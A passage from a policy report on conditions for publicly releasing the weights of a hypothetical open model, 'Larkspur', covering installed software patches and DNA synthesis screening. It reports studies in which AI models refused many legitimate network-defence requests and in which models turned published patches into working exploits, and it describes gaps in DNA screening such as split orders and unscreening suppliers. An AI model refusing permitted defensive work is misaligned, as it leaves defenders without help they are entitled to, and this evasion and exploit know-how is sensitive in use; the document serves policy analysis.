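In an opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank, the consultant Brian Williamson argues that capable attackers will get strong models whatever the rules are, so policymakers should ask whether defenders can get them too. He warns that restrictions may at best delay attackers and at worst leave defenders behind. The incident supports his concern about defenders, since it shows that safeguards can obstruct one. It is weaker evidence for his claim about attackers, because the attacker was a laboratory's own test system and its behavior reveals little about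 how quickly criminals find substitutes.

The incident also gives only limited support to the case against waiting. Hugging Face succeeded with GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks, so a delay that applied only to the most capable models would have left it available. But GLM-5.2 had come out only the month before, and a two-month delay on it would have forced the staff to use an older model. Nobody tested how well an older model would have done, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

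*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on a larger set of 2,390 requests that students had sent to AI models while defending computer networks in a US college competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused or avoided 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 18.9 percent for responding to break-ins, 34.3 percent for analyzing malware and 43.8 percent for making systems harder to attack. The models refused more often when students explained that they had permission (21.8 percent) than when they didn't (11.6 percent).

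The three models in that study date from 2024, so the percentages may not describe current services. A refusal also doesn't always stop the work, since a person can reword the request. But publishing weights would not remove every refusal. Llama 3.3, the study's open-weight model, refused 6.6 percent of requests without further fine-tuning, compared with 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A defender-first window can exclude defenders. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which was to be the first EU agency to get access, was still waiting at the start of June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Rules based on nationality can also divide a security team. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a security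 executive warns that blunt restrictions can slow patching at companies whose engineers come from many countries.

A developer can reduce these drawbacks without publishing the weights. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a tested model ready on their own machines. Commey suggests that a developer could give critical organizations a private copy to run or set up emergency access for investigators whose identity it has already checked. An analyst quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) wants US companies to replace blanket refusals with controlled access. For Larkspur, such arrangements would have to be working before March 1, 2027, because a hospital under attack can't wait a week for approval. Many hospitals lack the staff or hardware to run a large model, so they would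 need hosted emergency access or help from another organization.

### Weighing another month

The formula can help set the length of a wait if the drafter estimates the benefit and cost of waiting in dollars. Suppose, using invented figures, that protecting the hospitals in time is worth $100 million and that each month without the weights costs excluded defenders $2 million. Another month is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of protecting the hospitals in time by more than 2 percentage points.

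Defenders need 4.8 months on average and attackers need five, so the sixth month of waiting adds 2.2 percentage points to the chance of protection and the seventh adds 1.5. The developer should therefore publish after six months. If the monthly cost were only $1 million, the best wait would be seven months, so even a large error in the cost hardly changes the answer. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers three months, the best wait would be two months, and the chance of protection would be only 6 percent.

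This calculation leaves out opportunistic attackers. If most of them had no other model to use, a longer wait would be justified. It also assumes that excluded defenders suffer the same harm each month, although a single serious break-in could do more harm than all the others combined.

Spending on defense is more useful. If the developer helped hospitals cut their average deployment time to 2.4 months, the best wait at the original prices would fall from six months to five, and the chance of protection would rise from 0.47 to 0.64.

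## Making patched software vulnerabilities a release condition

Larkspur's draft milestone depends on whether hospitals and other operators have installed fixes for the flaws the model found. Installation is the last of five steps, after finding a flaw, confirming that it is real, writing a fix and shipping it to users. AI developers can easily count the flaws their models find, but the installation records belong to thousands of other organizations. A rule that only requires flaws to be "patched" doesn't specify whether a vendor must have written the fix, shipped it or waited for users to install it.

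### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws, and publishes counts for most of the five steps. The table gives the figures Anthropic (2026) reported for the year to November 2, 2026.

| Step | Count | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 37,966 candidates | How many are real |
| Confirm | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | How many were new, and how many will ever get a fix |
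| Report | 5,087 reports in 680 projects | How many of the unchecked reports are correct |
| Fix and ship | 629 flaws with a released patch | Whether each patch works and who has it |
| Install | No figure | How many machines are safe |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Six security firms then try to reproduce the candidates. They reviewed only about one in six and confirmed 94 percent of those. The confirmed flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this outside check.

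Maintainers had released patches for 12 percent of the reported flaws, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed them widely. Even if users had installed every one of those patches on 90 percent of the affected machines, that would have removed only about 11 percent of the exposure to the reported flaws, assuming all the flaws were equally widespread.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can check that nobody has altered the details. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, about a third of the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 findings, but the ledger gained only 15 fixes. A rule for Larkspur should name the record that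 the certifier will use, because otherwise the developer could choose whichever number suits it.

The rule should also specify who decides whether a flaw is real. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. That success rate is much lower than the outside firms' 94 percent, though curl is only one project and may have received reports that the firms never checked.

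Many published flaws get a CVE number, but counting these public identifiers is a poor way to count flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that three CVE numbers covered 316 internally reported bugs in Firefox 150. Some maintainers also ship fixes without publishing an advisory.

A patch may not work. noze's *Model-generated patches* summarizes a study in which only 26 percent of AI-written patches fixed the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Another 20 percent fixed it but changed the behavior, and 54 percent failed to fix it, added a new flaw, or both. Maintainers probably catch many bad patches before release, so the failure rate among shipped patches should be lower. Even so, someone should repeat the original attack on the updated software before the certifier counts a flaw as fixed.

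A drafter can combine the later steps in a simple formula, again treating all flaws as equally widespread:

> Share of exposure removed = share of known flaws reported × share of those fixed × share of machines updated

If Larkspur's developer reports 90 percent of the flaws, vendors fix 80 percent of those, and operators install the fixes on 90 percent of machines, about 65 percent of the exposure is removed. The developer could still truthfully announce that 90 percent of machines had every available patch.

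### What selected defenders achieved in 2026

The largest test of a defender-first window so far began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 outside launch partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organizations would use Mythos Preview to secure their software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

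The partners quickly found far more flaws than before. Anthropic's May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), lists more than 10,000 serious flaws, the figure Fasano and colleagues later cited. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By October, Anthropic's count of verified flaws for April through July had reached at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That count came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

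Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Anthropic said that most reports were less than 90 days old and that it had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. The 12 percent share in November suggests that the backlog did not clear on its own, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the later one covers flaws of every severity and includes many recent reports.

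Companies that can fix their own code did better than open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security product, business customers used the publicly available model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Mozilla gives the fullest account of a successful patching effort. It shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. These included fixes for the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla could start using Mythos Preview immediately because it had already built a system for finding and processing bugs with an earlier model. A developer could make good use of Larkspur's closed period by helping vendors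 build such systems before March 1, 2027.

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for the defenders who control important software. This is plausible for Mozilla but much less plausible for the volunteers who had patched an eighth of the reported flaws by November, and a hospital depends on software from both kinds of supplier.

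Anthropic tried to address the later steps. In June it added about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare, and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the patches. OpenAI gave partners early access to Astra, the model whose development it had slowed because of its hacking ability. Its Daybreak program also gives defenders early access to its models.

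Anthropic did not make wider release depend on any of this patching. In April it said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. In May and June it said that models of similar ability would become generally available once its own safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. These programs show how much defenders can do during a wait. The programs did not test what happens when anyone can download the weights, because Mythos Preview and Astra were closed models.

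### Why a published fix can make things worse

Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, so publishing the patch puts people who haven't installed it in more danger. This used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI speeds up turning patches into exploits. Given 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. The median gap between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and reaching users in a release was 19 days. The model also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, for about $2,000 each, without access to the source code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a closed model, and the Firefox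 tests used the engine outside the full browser.

An open-weight model can now do similar work. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had only information that was public when each version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). After an initial instruction, it chose the flaws and planned the attack without help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The goal was to produce the file-stealing web page that Lambert discussed.

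GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers triggered no safeguards or refusals from any provider of the model, although they described the task as a security exercise.

Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox experiment, including preparation and preliminary tests, so a beginner could not expect the same result for $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, which should make later attacks harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

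A milestone for Larkspur should therefore count only fixes that users have installed. If it counted published fixes, the developer could meet it when attackers had instructions for exploiting hundreds of flaws and hospitals had not yet installed the fixes. Releasing the weights then would give more people a tool for turning those instructions into attacks. Vendors can reduce the danger by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, but this is difficult for open-source projects that develop their code in public.

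The PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026 show what can happen when news of a vulnerability leaks before a fix is out. They were part of the wave of disclosures that people called "Black October", as Lambert recounts. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP. Researchers found the two critical flaws with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP shipped emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

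By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The rush may have worked, but it depended on website owners who could quickly update or restrict a server. Hospitals can't always do that with equipment that patients need.

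### Counting installed fixes

Some organizations can already measure installation automatically. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates, typically takes seven days to send a patch to 90 percent of enrolled devices but doesn't force them to restart until day 11. Until it restarts, a device that has downloaded the patch may still be running the vulnerable code. The certifier should therefore record the version each machine is running. Figures for enrolled devices also leave out organizations that don't use the service, which may install patches more slowly.

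The same average installation rate can leave very different numbers of hospitals with open flaws. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each need 20 critical fixes. If every hospital installs 18, the average is 90 percent, but every hospital still has two open flaws. If 900 hospitals install all 20 and the other 100 install none, the average is again 90 percent, but only 100 hospitals have open flaws. Larkspur's draft milestone avoids this problem by counting only systems with every critical fix.

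The certifier can inspect a random sample instead of every system. If it checks 300 systems and finds 20 or fewer without all the fixes, it can be fairly confident that coverage is above 90 percent, because a result that good would occur only about 3 percent of the time if coverage were exactly 90 percent. A sample of 60 with four unpatched systems has the same 93 percent patch rate as a sample of 300 with 20, but it is much weaker evidence, because a result at least that good would occur 27 percent of the time at 90 percent coverage. Systems whose operators refuse inspection should count as unpatched, since they may be more likely to lack fixes.

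In the United States, the certifier might get part of the record from Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse could keep one list of flaws and available fixes, which would settle disputes like the one over 217 and 629. Data on whether the fixes had been installed would still have to come from the hospitals or the companies that manage their computers.

Some equipment will never get a fix. Medical devices and industrial controllers often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the manufacturer can change, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting them. If 8 percent of the Listed Systems could never be patched, a 95 percent target would be impossible to meet. Removing those systems from the list would make the target achievable, but the equipment, such as old hospital scanners, would be as vulnerable as before.

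A better rule would let operators protect these devices in other ways. A hospital could replace a scanner, disconnect it from the internet or put it behind a firewall that blocks the attack. Anthropic recommends similar measures, such as safer default settings and detailed logs, because they help even when a patch hasn't arrived. A certifier can test whether an attacker could still reach a flaw, but should not count better logs alone as a fix. The certifier should also report these devices separately, so that everyone can see how much of the coverage depends on barriers rather than patches.

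### Whether a class of flaws can be closed

Even if everyone installs them, patches fix only the flaws that someone has found. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's technology chief for Firefox, is optimistic about finding the rest. He argues that attackers have an advantage as long as machines can't find bugs that a human could find with months of work, and that this advantage shrinks as all bugs become easy to find, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. But Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

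A drafter can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 200 critical flaws and the other finds 150, with 100 in common. The first team found two-thirds of the flaws that the second team found, so it probably found about two-thirds of all the flaws, and the total would be about 300. Together the teams found 250 different flaws, so about 50 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

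The estimate assumes that the teams' searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two teams using Larkspur would tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the true number remaining would probably be higher than 50. One team should therefore use a different model where possible. Neither team could count flaws that only a later model could find.

Vendors can sometimes stop a whole kind of attack by changing how the software works. Security researchers had repeatedly escaped one of Firefox's protective barriers by altering certain shared objects in its code. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. When it later reviewed logs from its AI bug searches, it found many attempts at the same kind of escape, all of which had failed. These failed attempts are better evidence for a milestone than a list of fixes, because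 the defense also stopped attacks nobody had reported.

Rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust can similarly remove most errors in how a program handles memory, but it doesn't fix mistakes in the program's logic, which can occur in any language. For example, Anthropic's dashboard lists a critical flaw in the messaging software Rocket.Chat that let attackers bypass authentication completely and gain administrator permissions.

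Formal verification can, within limits, prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. Engineers state exactly what the program must or must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the code obeys on every input the statement covers. AI models can now write many of these proofs, which makes the method more practical for a milestone. But a program proven free of memory errors may still check passwords incorrectly. The proof also applies only to the version that engineers verified and depends on assumptions about the hardware and other software.

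Verification would be most useful for small components on which many systems rely, such as wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A proof that the library rejects every forged certificate would be valuable, but device owners would still have to install the verified version. With such a proof, a certifier could declare that one version of a program is free of one specified kind of flaw, a much narrower claim than that hospital software is secure.

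### A bad draft and a better one

A drafter in a hurry might write:

> The Developer may release the Larkspur weights once vendors have patched substantially all serious vulnerabilities that the model has identified.

The developer and a hospital could disagree about nearly every word of this. Vendors could satisfy it by publishing code that no hospital has installed. The list of flaws would also keep growing for as long as anyone used Larkspur to search, so the condition might never hold. A better version fixes the list on a stated date and checks the machines themselves:

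> The Developer shall not release the Larkspur weights to the public until the Certifier declares in writing that three conditions are met. First, the Developer has reported every flaw on the Fix List to the responsible vendors. The Fix List contains each flaw in the Listed Software that Larkspur found before September 1, 2027 and that independent reviewers rated critical. Second, a random sample of at least 300 Listed Systems shows, with 95 percent confidence, that attacks using the flaws on the Fix List fail on at least 90 percent of Listed Systems. Third, independent testers using Larkspur, with an agreed computing budget, have searched the updated Listed Software again and found no more than five new critical flaws. A Listed System fails if its operator refuses inspection. A Listed System that cannot receive a fix passes only if its operator has replaced it or blocked every known route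 to the flaw.

The numbers are again invented. Part (b) covers both patches and barriers, because the certifier checks whether the attack works. The certifier should run those checks on copies of the hospitals' systems, since a test attack could crash a machine that a patient needs.

Part (c) covers flaws that aren't on the list. As in Marks's protocol, the testers should be free to fine-tune the model and connect it to other software. If they find, say, 40 new critical flaws, vendors must fix them and the testers must search again. This cycle could repeat for a long time, so the rule also needs a cap.

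The better draft may also take longer than the developer expects. Suppose vendors have every fix ready on September 1, 2027. At the deployment rate used earlier, an average of 4.8 months per system, 90 percent of systems would be fixed by about August 2028, five months after the date in the fixed delay. If the developer paid for technicians and halved the average time, hospitals would reach 90 percent in mid-February. The drafter could also limit the list to systems whose failure would endanger lives. Technicians could then concentrate on fewer machines, but the condition would not cover operators of other systems.

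## Making DNA synthesis screening a release condition

The other half of Larkspur's draft milestone requires that companies which together fill at least 95 percent of commercial DNA orders screen every order for dangerous sequences. Larkspur can give instructions for making a virus, but someone following them would still need the virus's genetic material. Most people would have to buy it, and the seller could refuse the order.

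### What the companies make and check

Researchers order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a synthesis company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, tests and gene therapies. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, with 33 percent of them in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the EU, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Some laboratories instead print DNA themselves with their own benchtop synthesizer.

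*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks. In sequence screening, software compares the order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens. In legitimacy screening, the supplier finds out whether a customer has a good reason to order a sequence the software flagged. Many do, since vaccine research often needs DNA from dangerous viruses. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* found that recent British, American, industry and international rules largely agree that a supplier should verify every customer's identity but needs to investigate the customer's purpose only when an order contains a "sequence of concern".

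Screening software is cheap, and some of it is free. Checking customers costs more because staff have to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18. For comparison, a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210.

IFP's authors and their research partners compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other points where someone could block a biological attack, and none looked as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA, and a DNA order, unlike an order for pipettes, shows what the customer wants to make. IFP's authors work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening projects, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

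Screening also suits a rule about open weights because users who remove Larkspur's refusals can't change what a supplier sees in their order. It works against people who use a rival's model too.

How much the DNA step matters depends on how hard the other steps are. Sentinel Bio co-funded a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory work. AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially help novices complete the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, although those with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. If Larkspur can get novices through the rest of the work, obtaining the DNA becomes a larger share of the remaining difficulty.

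### Which rules bind anyone

In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research could buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The first stage, planned for April 2025, applied to sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. A second stage, planned for October 2026, would have lowered the minimum to 50, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

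On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months after that deadline, on November 5, 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers, who could previously just declare that they screened, now need certification to serve federally funded customers. To serve them, suppliers must also run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through NIST-verified software, check who their customers are, report any order the software flags and keep their records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

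The policy takes full effect in October 2027, seven months after Larkspur opens to customers. It doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

Two bills would go further. In January, Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would require suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and undergo audits, with civil penalties of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). House members introduced a second bill on August 31, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows it still in committee. Both bills expire in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

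| Rule | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Yes, as a condition of funding | Recipients of federal life sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | In phases until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Not law | Private suppliers too | No date |
| H.R. 3029 | Not law, and would support only voluntary standards | Suppliers that choose to take part | No date |
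| UK screening guidance | No | Suppliers and their customers | October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | Not law yet | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| French order on listed pathogens | Yes | Anyone handling certain long pieces of their DNA | 2023 |
| ISO 20688-2 | No | Companies that choose to follow it | 2024 |

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) is the source for the British and EU entries and the ISO standard. The EU proposal would have member states audit suppliers and fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. A New Zealand bill that would make screening mandatory has stalled in a dispute over genetic modification. China has no national policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose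 members screen voluntarily.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. If a bill passed in March 2027, the department could finish the rules in March 2028, just as Larkspur's twelve-month delay ended. Suppliers would then need time to comply.

There is some evidence that binding rules change suppliers' behavior. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) reports that after France publicized its order in 2024, suppliers that served French researchers began adopting screening tools, including free ones, that they had previously declined. American funding rules also affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

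### How well screening works

Screening software does well on known sequences. NIST sent developers of screening tools a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report that every tool detected more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences.

Edison and colleagues tested whole companies and got a very different result. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of a nonprofit with no laboratory. They disguised the pieces lightly, so a supplier following the US guidance of the time would still have detected them. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the pieces, which together covered the virus's genome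 several times over.

Only one of the 36 suppliers asked for proof that the customer was authorized. It had noticed pieces of the gene for ricin, a poison also included in the test, but it shipped the influenza pieces without comment. Several weeks after the police were due to speak to the suppliers, the researchers ordered undisguised influenza pieces from eight US companies outside the IGSC, and all eight shipped them.

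The test could not show how often the software failed. Several IGSC members later told the researchers that they had detected the sequences and shipped them anyway, because each piece was legal and harmless by itself. They feared losing customers to less careful competitors. Larkspur's draft milestone would count these companies as protected, since it requires them to screen every order but doesn't say what they must do with a match.

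IFP describes the method as hotly debated but says that several unpublished studies reached the same overall conclusion. For example, *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, describes test orders planned for 2024 and 2025 that varied both the customers and the sequences. IFP's authors helped with one of the consortium's studies and have seen evidence from two others. The researchers withheld the results to avoid exposing weak suppliers, so outsiders can't check them. In 2025, IFP's authors also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. All of these tests predate the new US policy, which may improve screening.

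AI can also produce dangerous sequences that screening software may not detect. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers and partners used AI protein-design tools to redesign proteins of concern, then tested whether screening tools could still detect the genes for them. The tools missed thousands of the redesigned versions before their makers updated them. After the update, they caught 97 percent of the most dangerous ones, according to GlobalSpec.

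The remaining 3 percent may be less alarming than they sound, because the versions existed only on a computer and nobody knows how many of the proteins would work. IFP reports that when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins didn't reliably keep their function. But the design tools in the study dated from about 2023. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may already have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated. A screening tool that passed in 2025 might therefore fail against Larkspur.

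### How a few suppliers can defeat a high average

Suppose 10 of 200 suppliers don't screen, and these 10 are small and together fill 2 percent of orders. The other 190 screen every order and stop 95 percent of the dangerous ones they receive. Screening then covers 98 percent of orders, which is above the 95 percent in Larkspur's draft. If dangerous orders were spread among suppliers like ordinary ones, screening would stop about 93 percent of them.

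But an attacker can choose a supplier and try again after a refusal. The table gives the chance that an attacker gets the DNA, assuming each supplier's check is independent.

| What the attacker does | Ten suppliers don't screen | Every supplier screens |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one supplier at random | 10% | 5% |
| Tries up to ten, and nobody reports a refusal | 64% | 40% |
| Tries up to ten, and half of all refusals lead to an arrest | 18% | 10% |
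| Knows a supplier that doesn't screen | 100% | No such supplier |

Reporting refused orders helps more against a persistent attacker than getting the last ten suppliers to screen, because each further attempt then risks detection. It doesn't help against someone who already knows which supplier doesn't screen. The real chances would also differ because many suppliers use the same screening software, so a sequence that gets past one may get past others.

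IFP argues that one careless supplier doesn't undo everyone else's screening. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. In IFP's model, screening by a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly once 50 to 60 percent of them screen, and 80 percent is a reasonable target.

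This argument depends on attackers not knowing who screens. Car thieves could not find out, but a customer can learn something from every order a supplier accepts. The new US policy may also make this harder to hide, since federally funded researchers have to know which suppliers are certified. Even when attackers don't know, 80 percent leaves a large gap. Under the table's assumptions, the 18 percent chance in the third row would become 39 percent. IFP's model also includes people who never order because they fear getting caught, which would lower the figure, but nobody has measured how many there are.

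### Writing the milestone

IFP's target counts companies, which gives a one-person business the same weight as the world's largest supplier, so 80 percent of companies could screen while the largest didn't. Counting orders avoids this problem, but a high share of screened orders can hide small suppliers that don't screen, as the example shows. A drafter should set a target for orders and separately test every known supplier.

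The draft also doesn't say which countries' orders count toward the target. If it means orders worldwide, US policy alone can't meet the target. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. The federal government funds about 75 percent of US life sciences research. Multiplying the two puts federally funded customers' share of world purchases at 23 to 30 percent, though the true figure is probably lower because drug companies buy a lot of DNA with their own money. Suppliers that screen for federally funded customers may decide to screen for everyone, which would raise the share of orders screened. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the entire US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide.

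Limiting the milestone to suppliers that ship to the United States would make it easier to meet. But it would leave much of the danger unaddressed, because a virus made abroad with unscreened DNA could still spread to the United States.

Benchtop machines need a separate count because a laboratory that prints its own DNA doesn't place an order. Under the new US policy, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rule applies only to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in laboratories, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but doesn't require it. IFP says few machines are in use so far, so manufacturers could probably replace or update most of them at a modest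 cost if they started soon.

Short pieces of DNA are also hard to screen, because each carries little information and a supplier may see only part of what a customer is buying. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid orders*, recommend judging short pieces together, both within an order and across orders. Doing this across companies requires a shared system. S. 3741, a bill in Congress, would have suppliers support one, but the forum post *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* points out that the bill says the government "may" maintain the system, which doesn't require it to. A drafter who wants the milestone to cover split orders has to write that into it.

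Screening software also has to keep up with AI. The US policy calls for a review at least every four years, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to require one every two years, but Larkspur's closed period may last only one year. The milestone should therefore set a deadline for installing software updates rather than rely on changes to the law. The developer could help by giving the makers of screening software access to Larkspur on March 1, 2027, so that they can learn which sequences the model helps to disguise and update the software before anyone can download the weights.

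Blind test orders are the best evidence that all of this works together, because they test the software, the staff and the company's willingness to turn away a customer. If testers send 59 orders and suppliers refuse every one, the certifier can be 95 percent confident that suppliers would refuse more than 95 percent of such orders. But the choice of suppliers matters as much as the number of orders. If testers in the example above picked suppliers in proportion to their sales, there would be a 30 percent chance that none of the 59 orders went to a company that didn't screen. Testing all 200 suppliers would find all ten that didn't screen.

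With these changes, the biological half of the milestone could read:

> The Developer shall not release the Larkspur weights to the public until the Certifier declares in writing that four conditions hold worldwide. First, the suppliers that together fill at least 95 percent of synthetic DNA orders verify every customer, screen every order, and refuse any sequence of concern unless they have confirmed a legitimate use. Second, within the previous 90 days, testers have sent blind orders to every known supplier, including orders split between suppliers, and every supplier that shipped any of them has since passed a new test or stopped selling to the public. Third, at least 95 percent of benchtop machines in use refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Fourth, the screening software detects at least 95 percent of a confidential set of sequences that testers designed with Larkspur's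 help, and suppliers install each update within 30 days.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. It resembles Marks's demand that companies start screening or shut down, and no developer can make a foreign supplier do either. Drafters who find this condition unrealistic could let a few suppliers fail it, but an attacker who finds one of those suppliers will face no screening.

The certifier should publish the overall results without naming the suppliers that failed, since attackers could use those names to decide where to order DNA. Outsiders would then be able to verify less of the certificate for themselves.

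These conditions are unlikely to be met by March 2028 under present plans. Only the US policy has a date before then, and NIST's work on it depends on funding. 王 reports that Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, doubts that the funding is certain.

### What screening cannot stop

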